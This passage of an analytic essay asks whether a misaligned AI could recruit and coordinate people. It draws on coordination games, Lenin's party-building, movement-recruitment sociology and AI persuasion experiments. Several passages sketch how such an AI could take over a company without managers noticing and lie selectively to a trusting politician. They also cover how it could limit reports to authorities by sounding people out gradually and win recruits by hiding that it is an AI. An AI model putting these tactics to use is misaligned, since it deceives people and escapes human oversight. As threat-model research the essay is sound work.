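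Halac and colleagues then show that the firm can pay less on average by keeping its workers uncertain about their rank. It might offer the first worker 40 or 20 with equal probability and tell the second only the odds. The second now works for about 26.70, and the average total falls from 60 to about 56.70. So public offers aren't always best for an organiser. But the second worker has to know the odds and trust the firm to keep to them, and the saving disappears if workers can prove to each other what their contracts say.

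Punishing shirkers doesn't remove the difficulty, because enforcement is another coordination problem. Chwe notes that people are usually willing to take part in sanctions only if others do.

People who all want to coordinate can still disagree about how. Chwe mentions Ghana, where many people would like a common indigenous national language but differ over which it should be. Recruits could similarly disagree about who gives the orders or whose warehouse to use. They might all prefer either answer to a split, in which case who is right matters less than having somebody whose decision they expect each other to follow.

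Finally, recruits may leave. If one of the four goes, the other three still gain 2 each and stay. If two go, the remaining pair lose 1 each and have no reason to continue. Suppose each recruit has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any month. Without replacements, the project has about a 93 percent chance of collapsing within a year. If the organiser can replace a single leaver by the end of each month, the chance falls to a little under half. The remaining risk comes from two or more people leaving in the same month. Departures matter much less to a persuader whose converts act separately, because if two of four drop out, the other two carry on as before.

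### Is it all conversation?

A defender of the objection can reply that coordination only adds more persuasion, because each of these tasks is also done through conversation. The organiser assigns a job by telling someone to do it, settles a dispute by persuading the parties to agree, and replaces someone who leaves by recruiting another person.

Some experimental evidence suggests that talk matters. In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) set up small firms in which employees' earnings depended on all of them making a high effort. Without a manager's intervention, the groups always failed to coordinate. Managers could try to fix this by raising financial incentives or by communicating, and Brandts and Cooper report in the published version that communication worked better. The best messages asked for high effort, pointed out that everyone would benefit from it,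 and implied that the employees were well paid.

So the reply is right that a persuasive organiser would have an advantage long after recruitment, and that an AI that works through text would do most of its organising by talking. But the successful messages were mostly about what the employees could gain by working hard together, and the employees didn't need to admire the firm.

Suppose four equally eloquent organisers each look after one recruit and can't communicate with one another. Each can convince its recruit that the project is excellent. Each can also insist that the other three recruits are coming, and if all four believe it, all four will come. This is the best case for the reply, since private persuasion can produce a turnout.

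But the organisers also have to name a day. If each picks one at random from the next thirty, the chance that all four choose the same day is one in 27,000. Some dates may stand out, such as the first of the month, which would improve the odds. Greater eloquence wouldn't, because it would only make each recruit more likely to come on the day their own organiser named. One organiser of ordinary ability could speak to all four recruits and give them the same day.

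A single organiser can make what it tells one recruit fit what it tells the rest, even when every message is private. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Uncertainty with Incentives and Information*, show how an organiser can design the information for each recruit separately, but their procedure also involves choosing how likely each possible ranking of the whole group should be. In Matouschek, Powell and Reich's *Organizing Modular Production* (2023), the head of a firm decides whom each employee will inform, and each link between two people has a cost. Each link is a conversation, but someone has to choose the links, and a poor choice can leave people without a fact they all need.

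An AI that won over the head of an existing company could leave these choices to the company's managers, who probably wouldn't know that its purpose had changed.

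## How have revolutionary parties and religious movements won their members?

The founders of a revolutionary party or a new religion seldom have a company to take over. They usually start with a few followers and little money, and they often need people for work that is risky, secret or hard to check, which is the hardest kind to get done by paying for it. If any organisers have to convince recruits before the recruits will act, it should be these founders. Their groups are therefore a much more favourable test of the objection's second premise than a website where strangers apply for $25 errands.

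### Many ideas for a few people, few ideas for many

Russian Marxists at the end of the nineteenth century, who called themselves Social Democrats, recruited illegally and argued at length about how to do it. In *What Is To Be Done?* (1902), Lenin defended a distinction that Georgi Plekhanov, the founder of Russian Marxism, had drawn between propagandists and agitators. Neither word was an insult. A propagandist presents many ideas to one or a few people, while an agitator presents only one or a few ideas to a mass of people.

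In Lenin's example, a propagandist dealing with unemployment explains why capitalism inevitably produces crises and why society must become socialist. Only a few people will grasp the whole argument because there is so much to take in. An agitator picks a fact that the audience already knows, such as an unemployed worker's family starving to death, and uses it to rouse anger at a single injustice. Lenin added that propagandists work mainly in print and agitators mainly by speaking. He linked print with the smaller number of people because he was counting those who would follow the whole argument, even though a pamphlet can reach more people than a speech.

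Propagandists and agitators both change what people believe. Alexander Martynov, who wrote for a rival journal, wanted to reserve the word "agitation" for calling on the masses to take concrete actions. Lenin thought it "sheer nonsense" to make this a separate function. In his view, the call to act either follows naturally from the pamphlet or speech, or is purely executive work. His example was the German campaign against corn duties, in which theorists, journalists and speakers argued for free trade while workers collected signatures in factories and homes. These workers didn't have to win the argument about tariffs again, but in this campaign others had already made it.

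The order is less clear in Lenin's account of the factory leaflets that Social Democrats printed in the 1890s. The leaflets exposed low pay and bad conditions at particular workplaces, and workers sent the organisers a flood of reports to print. The leaflets produced shared demands and a readiness to strike, and employers sometimes gave way as soon as one appeared. The workers must have known much of what the leaflets said, since they had supplied it. Lenin credits the leaflets' moral influence, but they may also have worked by creating common knowledge, since everyone in the factory could see others reading the same complaints.

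### Plenty of helpers and too few organisers

Between 1894 and 1901 the usual unit of the movement was the study circle. As Lenin describes it, a few students who saw Marxism as a call to fight made contact with some workers and began to teach them and write leaflets. They won sympathy and money, and recruited young sympathisers as members. They grew bolder with success, and when they started a newspaper or organised a demonstration, the police arrested them. The police had usually known the leaders since their student days and had waited to gather evidence. They left a few members free "for breeding", so that these members would form a new circle the police could watch.

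One writer whom Lenin quotes estimated that a young agitator could work for four to six months before being arrested. D'Amato (2008), in *The myth of Lenin's elitism*, says local committees lasted two months on average. New members still kept coming. Lenin thought that Russian society produced many people ready to help, but that the movement could not use them because it had nobody able to arrange work for them all.

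His remedy was a small, secret organisation of professional revolutionaries, people who made revolution their occupation and trained for years to evade the police. He wanted the trade unions and reading circles around it to be as numerous and open as possible. He argued that a smaller, better-trained core would be harder for the police to uncover, so more people could safely take part in the wider movement.

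Lenin also wanted to divide the work into very small tasks. Clerks and officials in the post office, the railways, the customs and even the police could each perform one minor service without entering the illegal core. Most of them could never have become professional revolutionaries, and if they were arrested, such a small offence would hardly justify a trial. An AI might split up a job for hired workers in a similar way, but Lenin believed that his helpers would never do the work unless they were convinced that it was necessary and important.

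He illustrates this with a factory inspector who passed information to the Social Democrats but complained that he didn't know whether it reached anyone who could use it. The inspector already sympathised with the cause but doubted that there was an organisation able to use his information, and a better speech about socialism would not have settled that doubt. Lenin's helpers did need convincing, but partly that the organisation worked, which only competent organising could make true.

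### A newspaper that built an organisation

In *Where to Begin?*, Lenin (1901) called for a newspaper for the whole of Russia, partly as a tool for mass persuasion but also as a "collective organiser". He compared it to the scaffolding round a building, which marks out the structure and helps the builders to communicate, divide the work and see what they have achieved together.

The organising came from the practical work of producing and distributing the paper. Each town needed people to send in reports and distribute copies regularly, so the party would need a network of local agents who stayed in touch with one another and got used to regular duties. Lenin expected these agents to become the skeleton of a national party, which could support a student demonstration one day and a peasant uprising later. An agent who delivered the paper on time was useful whatever he thought of its editorials,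 whereas a reader convinced by an article might still do nothing. The paper's reach, meaning the size of its readership, would therefore have been a poor measure of how well it organised people.

The newspaper, *Iskra*, first appeared in December 1900, and by the party congress of 1903 most local organisations had joined forces with it. The Soviet editors of Lenin's works credit the paper with a decisive role in uniting them, but they were writing the winning side's official history. The unity was also brief, as the congress split the party into Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, and Lenin left the editorial board within months. He thought a spontaneous outburst was much more likely to bring down the tsar than organisation alone, and he wanted a party that would be ready when one came.

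### Members whom leaders can deploy

The American sociologist Philip Selznick built a general model from this tradition in *The Organizational Weapon* (1952). His "combat party" turns members of a voluntary association into disciplined agents whom leaders can deploy much as an army deploys its personnel.

Blumer's *Review of The Organizational Weapon* summarises Selznick's account, in which communists used agents less to indoctrinate the masses than to capture the groups through which a society works, such as labour unions, veterans' organisations and youth groups. The agents had to gain access to a group, neutralise rivals for its leadership, make their own position look legitimate, and then mobilise the group. A few secret party members might win a union's official posts by campaigning for its existing aims more energetically than anyone else, without its ordinary members having to become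 communists.

Selznick describes the party's own members as thoroughly indoctrinated, insulated from outside influences and forbidden to dispute the party's aims. His model therefore combines intense persuasion of a few people with the capture of organisations that already have many members. The warehouse plan, with one persuaded manager and paid technicians, is similar.

Blumer admired the book but thought it paid too little attention to the many cases where these tactics had failed. The successes show how a few disciplined members captured a union, but without the failures it is hard to know how often they can do so. In *Old Fables in New Jargon*, a hostile review in a Marxist magazine, Harris (1952) argues that no party like the one Selznick describes existed before Stalin reshaped the communist parties, because Lenin's party allowed factions and open criticism. Harris had political reasons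 for separating Lenin from Stalin, and concedes that the Bolsheviks abolished factions in 1921, while calling the measure temporary. Selznick's model may describe some later parties well, but it is doubtful evidence about how the Bolsheviks grew from a few study circles.

### Did Lenin think workers had to be convinced from outside?

Selznick's reading fits a common picture of Lenin as an elitist who distrusted ordinary workers. *Plekhanov, Lenin and Working-Class Consciousness* (Mayer, 1997) supports an important part of that picture. Lenin claimed in 1902 that workers left to themselves would fight only for better wages and conditions, and that educated outsiders would have to bring socialism to them. Mayer sees obvious authoritarian implications in this claim and argues that Plekhanov disagreed with it. Plekhanov thought workers would eventually become socialists even if nobody taught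 them, because the struggle for small concessions would give them the persistence and courage for a larger one.

The historian Lars Lih reads the same book very differently. In *Lenin's legacy*, Lih sees a Lenin exhilarated by how fast the workers were awakening, and argues that he valued organisation because it channelled enthusiasm that was already growing. One of the book's first readers later recalled that "struggle, risk and danger" had attracted him and his fellow activists. D'Amato, a socialist editor, adds that Lenin borrowed the claim about outsiders from Karl Kautsky, the leading German Marxist, and never used it again. In 1905 Lenin recommended about eight workers for every two intellectuals on party committees.

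These writers are partly answering different questions. Mayer has good evidence about where Lenin thought socialist ideas came from. Lih and D'Amato are more convincing about where he thought willing people came from, because he complained that the movement couldn't use all its helpers, and he would hardly have done so if he had believed the workers were apathetic. The supply of willing people matters more for recruitment. Low pay and police violence had made many Russians ready to act before a Social Democrat spoke to them, so an organiser could begin by finding them.

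Two schoolboys took different routes into the movement. According to *Revolution and Politics in Russia*, Boris Nicolaevsky, later a historian of the movement, had close friends among both the Social Democrats and their rivals, the Socialist Revolutionaries. He chose the Social Democrats because he preferred their position, although he knew little about it. Since he had friends in both parties, friendship can't explain his choice. Vasilii Gorelov, who shared a school bench with him and later became a local revolutionary hero, had no contact with the movement before he joined a circle. Friendship may well explain how he came to join.

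### Bonds with people already inside

Two boys prove very little, and sociologists have since studied larger numbers of recruits. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, examined how people came to join a small sect whose beliefs most Americans found strange. It was an early branch of the Unification Church, on the West Coast, and the two sociologists drew on the life histories of its members. They proposed seven conditions, which Greil and Rudy quote in full:

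1. The person feels lasting and acute tension.
2. They look for solutions to problems in religious terms.
3. They come to see themselves as a religious seeker.
4. They meet the group at a turning point in their life.
5. They form an emotional bond with a member, or already have one.
6. Their attachments outside the group are absent or lose their force.
7. They have intensive contact with members, if they are to become a "deployable agent".

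The last condition, which uses Selznick's word, separates two kinds of convert. Lofland and Stark called people "verbal converts" if they sincerely professed the beliefs but did little about them, and "total converts" if they also worked for the group. In their account, daily contact with other members turned verbal converts into total ones.

The first three conditions describe the person rather than the group's skill at persuasion, so a recruiter would do better to look for such people than to try to create them. But these three conditions also have the weakest support. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model on converts in the United States to Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement. They found good support for only two of its seven conditions, emotional bonds and intensive contact. Breschel reports that Lofland himself never meant the model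 to apply to other movements.

In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson examined how people first came into contact with a movement rather than why they converted. They combined evidence on Nichiren Shoshu with a study of Texas students and published research on other groups. About 82 percent of the Nichiren Shoshu members had joined through someone they already knew. Hare Krishna was the main exception among the groups compared, finding most of its members in public places. They suggested that a movement that demands all of its members' time will rely more on recruiting strangers, because its members have few outside friends left to invite.

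The 82 percent figure doesn't by itself show that friends are better recruiters than strangers. If members invited 900 friends and 100 strangers, and one in ten of each group joined, 90 percent of the recruits would have come through friends, even though friends were no more likely than strangers to say yes. Nichiren Shoshu members also put considerable effort into recruiting strangers in the street, so inviting more friends than strangers is probably not the whole explanation. A better test would compare people who had the same chance to take part.

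### Volunteers who withdrew

Doug McAdam found such a comparison in the records of Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that took mostly white students from northern universities to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in summer schools. Opponents beat volunteers, bombed churches, and murdered three of the campaign's workers in its first days. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), McAdam used application forms to compare 720 people who went with 239 who withdrew before the summer.

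The forms asked applicants why they wanted to go. Those who went and those who did not gave similar reasons, and both groups were strongly committed to the campaign's aims. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other people who were going.

This is stronger evidence than a convert's life story, because the applicants wrote down their reasons before they knew what they would do. A quarter of a highly convinced group stayed at home, so conviction was not enough. But the study can't show that conviction was unnecessary, since almost nobody applied without it. McAdam thought belief in the cause made people willing to consider going, and experience and friends helped them follow through. Applicants with friends in the campaign may also have been more determined in some way the forms didn't record.

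An applicant whose friend is also going has company on the journey and somebody to rely on in Mississippi, and would lose some of the friend's respect by backing out. Most of these are real changes in the applicant's situation, so they count as inducements rather than persuasion, even though no organiser provided them. The friend's place on the bus is also good evidence that others will turn up, which the four recruits in the coordination game lacked.

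### Activists who joined before they agreed

McAdam's volunteers believed in the cause before they set out, but the sociologist Ziad Munson found many activists who got involved before they believed. For *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008), he interviewed campaigners against abortion in four American cities, and people who shared their views but had never become active. Nearly half of the activists had been undecided about abortion or had supported abortion rights when they first became involved.

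Recruitment usually began when a change in a person's life, such as moving to a new town or starting college, brought them into contact with someone in the movement, who invited them to a meeting or a march. They went for ordinary social reasons and learned the movement's arguments from the people they met there. Firm beliefs came later, and regular activism after that. Munson also interviewed inactive people, who held the beliefs but had never taken the first step toward activism.

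Plekhanov had similarly expected workers to become socialists by fighting for better pay. Snow and Machalek (1983) warned sociologists against treating every member of a religious group as a convert, since members' commitment varies widely. Some of the people who do a group's work are not believers.

These findings count against the claim that persuasion must come first, if that means recruits have to accept the aims before they act. The claim is nearly always true if it means only that somebody has to talk them into coming, but that is a much smaller task. A friend who says "come with me on Thursday" has to overcome a preference for staying in, and can offer an evening together as a reason.

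Munson's activists did come to believe in their cause, so their recruitment involved plenty of persuasion, but much of it happened after the movement had given them something to do and people to do it with. Organisation came first and produced much of the persuasion, whereas the objection treats persuasion as a step towards organisation. An organiser who followed this route could begin with dull, harmless tasks and leave the argument to the other members.

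Recruiting people through friends before they share a movement's convictions may work less well when the work is dangerous. A friend's casual suggestion was unlikely to be enough to bring someone into Freedom Summer. But many of McAdam's volunteers had already done safer civil rights work, and their application forms can't show whether their convictions led them to that work or grew out of it. The two studies are compatible if people often join for the company, acquire convictions from one another, and only then take serious risks.

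### Memories, survivors and missing friends

Most of this evidence depends on what members remember about joining. McKinnon notes that everyone revises their life story to some extent and that religious converts do so more sharply, which makes their accounts difficult to use as evidence. A convert who learns from a sect to see their past as miserable may report the tension that Lofland and Stark put first on their list. Munson's interviews have this problem too, though the direction of the error is uncertain. Activists might like to think they had always held their views, in which case he has understated how many joined without them. They might equally enjoy telling a story about a change of heart, which would lead him to overstate the number.

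The movements in these studies also lasted long enough to be studied. Most of the circles that Lenin described lasted only months, yet they seem to have found members in much the same way as the few whose leaders later governed Russia. Good recruitment therefore can't explain why those few survived, and the histories of successful parties probably make their methods look more reliable than they were. The anti-abortion movement and Freedom Summer also recruited openly. They could advertise a meeting or print an application form, which an organiser who needs secrecy mostly can't do.

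Friendship may be the hardest part of recruitment for an AI, because it has no existing friendships with recruits and can't accompany them in person. It could try to form a bond during recruitment, which Lofland and Stark's fifth condition allows, and some people already feel close to companion chatbots. It is unknown whether such a bond would have the same effect, because these studies covered only ties between people. The ties that mattered in Freedom Summer also included those among the volunteers, which a recruit who knows only the AI would lack.

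An AI could get round this by recruiting one sociable person who then brings in friends, or by introducing its recruits to one another and giving them something to do together. Either approach would make the group easier to find. The Russian police could raid circle after circle because they already knew who the student leaders were, and every friend a recruit brings in is another person investigators can question.

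## Can AI systems persuade individuals to act, not only to agree?

Without existing friendships to draw on, an AI would have to rely heavily on conversation to recruit people. How well that works depends on the goal. The goal might be for a technician only to agree that a flood-warning system is a good idea, which requires no work from her, or to give up a Saturday to install servers for it, or to look after those servers for a year. Researchers have measured changes of opinion in tens of thousands of people. They have also measured single acts, but mostly ones that required very little of people. The best evidence on continued work comes from an experiment that wasn't about persuasion.

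### Changes of opinion

Much of the evidence comes from researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after talking with a model that argued for a set position. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.34 percentage points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence increased the effect to 10.60 points.

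Personalising the argument to the participant made little difference to how persuasive the models were. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and trained others on data that also covered age, gender and party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Holding a conversation mattered much more. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. But a conversation has room for many more facts than 200 words, so the gain may not come from responding to the person.

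Personal information could still be useful to an organiser in other ways. An organiser who knows that a technician is short of work can infer that she might accept $200, even though this fact adds little to an argument about tax policy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Participants chatted by text with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

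The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since false claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as true ones.

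An organiser that sends short text messages would therefore lose much of this advantage. It is also unclear whether presenting many facts, which suits an argument about policy, would get people to act.

### Signing a petition and giving away a pound

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes in which the AI tried to persuade them raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral conversation with an AI. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total.

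The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, though these are too few data points to rule out a moderate relationship. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

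The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions moved mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. Political scientists call getting existing supporters to act mobilisation. The AI changed what these supporters did without having to win them over. Lenin's party similarly needed to find work for sympathisers it already had. An organiser that only wants things done may get more from finding people who already agree with it than from trying to persuade others.

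For a donation experiment in their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each of 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after talking with a canvasser, an AI trying to raise money, or an AI on a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the fundraising AI raised it by 21.3 pence. With the fundraising AI, the share of participants who gave something was 6 percentage points higher, and those who gave also gave more.

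This is good evidence that an AI can talk people into a small sacrifice, which counts as persuasion in the narrow sense. But the canvassers had to work by text, and some may be better in person. Participants could also lose no more than a pound, which the researchers had just given them, so we can't know whether the AI could have persuaded them to give £5 or £500.

### What is left after a few months

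In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the original conversation, and gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months. The table shows the effects compared with a neutral conversation. The immediate opinion figures cover only the conversations that the researchers followed up.

| Outcome | AI, immediately | Human persuaders, immediately | AI, months later | Human persuaders, months later |
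|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy (percentage points) | 12.9 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Gift out of £1 (pence) | 21.3 | 6.6 | Not detectable | Not detectable |

An earlier follow-up, in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, found more lasting change. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after one month. The results are compatible if most of the effect fades over the following months, though the experiments used different models and issues.

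Both follow-ups measured the remaining effect of one or a few short conversations. An AI organiser would presumably keep talking to its recruits, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. If each conversation only restores what has faded since the last, the AI would have to keep talking to its recruits indefinitely to maintain their enthusiasm. That may not be expensive for an AI, but it would leave a long record of messages.

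### A week of friendship and a year of debt

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would agree to a request after a week of regular contact. Each of 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent of participants agreed when the AI asked, and 18 percent agreed when the human did. Participants also reported more trust in the AI.

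With 22 participants, the difference is about six people. The AI and human partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were from the lead researcher's university and did the job as part of their normal duties. So the result is weak evidence on whether an AI makes a better friend than a person who wants to be one. It does suggest that an AI can form a bond with a stranger within a week and use it to get a small favour, at least if it hides that it is an AI.

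The same researchers studied romance scams, in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a stranger working mostly by text can clearly get people to do very costly things. The comparison with recruitment is limited because scammers drop targets who have little money or rarely reply, and because victims think they are getting richer, so they never knowingly accept the cost. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, but the gangs still left the final extraction of money to senior human staff.

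The averages over paid volunteers in the other experiments may understate what a persuader could get from people it chose carefully.

Evidence against AI persuasion comes from debt collection, where people know what they are being asked to give up. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that telephoned borrowers who had missed a payment. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers until the fifth day after the due date and others to human callers throughout. By day five, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue balance than the human callers. Humans then took over the AI's cases and recovered most of the difference, but a gap of about 1 percent of the original late payment remained a year later. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also slightly more likely to be late with each of their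 next 12 monthly payments.

Much of the problem seems to have been that borrowers made fewer promises to the AI and were less likely to keep them. In the first call they answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with a human caller. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel they owe anything to a machine. If so, this would be a serious weakness in an AI organiser, because recruits whose tasks depend on one another need to rely on each other's promises to turn up.

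However, the lender was still upgrading its AI callers' ability to understand speech in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and callers that understand speech poorly may get fewer promises regardless of how people feel about machines. An AI could also pretend to be human. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as good human callers did, but made 80 percent fewer sales when they began by disclosing that they were AI. But the 2026 study of expert persuaders cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

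### Seventy thousand job applicants

Applicants who knew they were talking to an AI still took jobs afterwards. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. The recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or a voice AI, and let a third group choose. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human. They were also more likely to start work and stay, and those hired were no less productive.

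An August 2025 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), also called *Voice AI in Firms*, reports that the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines and that the AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI. The share of applicants who received offers rose from 8.70 percent with human interviewers to 9.73 percent with the AI. Among all applicants, the AI interviews increased the share who started work by 18 percent and the share still employed after a month by 17 percent.

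At first sight the AI persuaded people to take a job and stick with it. But if it had won applicants over, the effect should have been clearest when they decided whether to accept an offer, and both groups accepted at similar rates. Among those who accepted, people with an AI interview were 6 percent more likely to start. Multiplying the two increases gives

1.12 × 1.06 ≈ 1.19

which is close to the overall increase of 18 percent in job starts. Roughly two-thirds of that increase therefore came from human recruiters making more offers.

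The remaining third is harder to explain. The AI may have given applicants a better picture of the job or made them keener on it. But the AI interviews also covered more topics, which may have led recruiters to choose people who were more likely to turn up. Because recruiters used different information to pick applicants in the two groups, those who accepted offers were no longer random samples.

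Some applicants also selected themselves. About 5 percent ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and those who stayed may have wanted a job more. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, offers some evidence that finishing the interview is a sign of motivation, even in people who do badly. Five months later, 21 percent of candidates who had completed an AI interview and failed it reported a new job, compared with 16 percent of those who never completed it.

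Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's advantage to more consistent interviews that collect more useful information. Selection seems to explain most of the effect better than persuasion does, and the experiment can't show how much persuasion contributed to the rest. To separate the two, a firm could first choose whom to hire and then randomly assign an AI or a human to persuade each person to start the job.

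Even if persuasion explained the whole remainder, these employees were working for an ordinary company that paid them. The AI wasn't their employer and wasn't recruiting them to a cause. One month is also a short time, even in an industry where many workers leave within a year. The experiment is better evidence that an AI can help to fill paid jobs than that it can inspire loyalty. It fits the view that an organiser can often get people to work without persuading them of anything beyond the terms of the job.

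### Trusting an adviser that is usually right

The persuasion experiments gave an AI minutes or days with someone who had no reason to trust it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a more capable AI could influence people as an adviser they rely on, rather than as a salesman. The post's scenario involves AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely. A politician who followed such an AI's advice would usually benefit, and one who insisted on checking it would move more slowly than rivals who didn't. The AI would also summarise what the politician reads and advise the people around them. It could mislead by highlighting some true evidence and leaving out the rest, so it might seldom need to lie.

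The post doesn't claim that such an AI could convince people of everything. The suspicion about the politician's longtime adviser is surprising but possible. According to the post, an AI probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to.

A calculation shows why trusting the AI could be reasonable. Suppose its claims have been wrong 1 percent of the time and checking a claim costs $200 in staff time. If acting on a false claim would cost $10,000, the expected loss from not checking is $100, so checking isn't worth it. If it would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000, and the politician should check.

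The argument is therefore strongest for claims of moderate importance. But the 1 percent is an average over everything the AI has told the politician, and a misaligned AI would choose where to lie. It could tell the truth about hundreds of bridges and budgets, then lie about the one adviser it wants removed. Checking a claim helps only if the politician can find evidence that doesn't come from the same AI.

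One reader objected in the comments that this describes people deferring to competence and hardly depends on skill at persuasion. The reader pointed out that human technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and democracies have survived them. The post's author replied that an AI might not need to be very persuasive, because most of its influence would come from its record and its control over information. But the author thought human advisers had done limited damage only because each could influence few decision-makers, who still did most of the thinking themselves. The reader agreed that the temptation to defer to very capable AIs would probably be strong, but still thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

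On the narrow definition, each of them is right about part of the process. Good advice about a bridge is a real benefit, so a politician who keeps using the AI to get it is responding to an incentive. The false claim about the adviser changes only what the politician believes, so it is persuasion, even if a plain sentence is enough. It relies on trust the AI earned by being competent.

An experiment in which an AI argues with a stranger for 14 minutes can't detect the influence an AI gains by giving someone good advice for two years. Researchers could get closer by having people use an AI adviser for some months, then having either that adviser or an unfamiliar one make the same harmless false claim in the same words. Any difference in how people respond would be due to the relationship rather than the argument.

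It is also unclear how much this kind of trust would help with recruitment. Dropping an adviser is a normal part of a politician's job and carries no risk of prison. Someone who trusts an AI about budgets might be much more careful if it suggested renting a warehouse under a false name. Deference could be more useful for coordinating people who are already willing. If everyone in an office follows the same adviser and knows that the others do too, the adviser only has to name a day for them all to expect one another to turn up.

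### Risk, secrecy and time

None of these experiments asked anyone to run a serious risk, keep a secret from the police, or work for months without a wage. The largest effect on giving in the donation experiment was 21 pence per person, whereas the risk of prison added $50,000 to the technician's price. Extending the results to such requests would be guesswork. People may resist much harder when the stakes are real, but an organiser could also spend a year persuading one person, far longer than any of the persuasion experiments here.

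Ethics committees would rightly refuse to let researchers recruit people for dangerous crimes, but some of the missing evidence would be easier to get. An AI could ask participants to keep a harmless secret, and the researchers could then have someone else offer to buy it. Researchers could also pay people for one session of dull volunteer work and count how many come back unpaid after talking to an AI.

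Average effects may also be a poor guide to recruitment for risky work, because the organiser needs only a few people and they needn't be typical. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to such work after talking to an AI. The donation experiment's AI group, with about 1,500 people, would probably include nobody like that, while an AI that talked to a million people would find about 100.

The AI would also have made its proposal to 999,900 people who refused. If one in a thousand of them reported it, the authorities would receive about 1,000 reports, or ten for every recruit. The AI could reduce the number of reports by sounding people out gradually and making the real proposal only to those who seemed willing. How well this would work depends on how many people agree and how many report the approach. The experiments did not measure either for anything illegal or dangerous.

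## What happened when AI agents needed people to work for them?

On the marketplace for hiring people, AI agents attracted many applicants but rarely hired any, and participants in the persuasion experiments were asked for one small act at most. Three episodes from 2025 and 2026 went further. An AI agent hired and managed the staff of a shop in San Francisco. Another agent pressed the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code. ChatGPT users campaigned to keep a chatbot that its maker wanted to retire. The questions for each episode are which people the AI approached and how many, what it told or offered them, and whether their actions depended on one another.

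### Hiring staff for a shop

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests how AI systems behave when they run real businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month and put Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge of it. Luna got $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to open a store and make a profit. The store, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026.

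News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the lab wants to show that AI can hire and manage people. The lab therefore presumably expected Luna to hire someone, but hiring still seems to have been Luna's own step towards the goal. According to the lab's launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, the shop has staff "because Luna knew that she needed them". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, expects other AIs to have the same need. He told Time that AIs will create a lot of value but "will be bottlenecked by physical labour", according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*.

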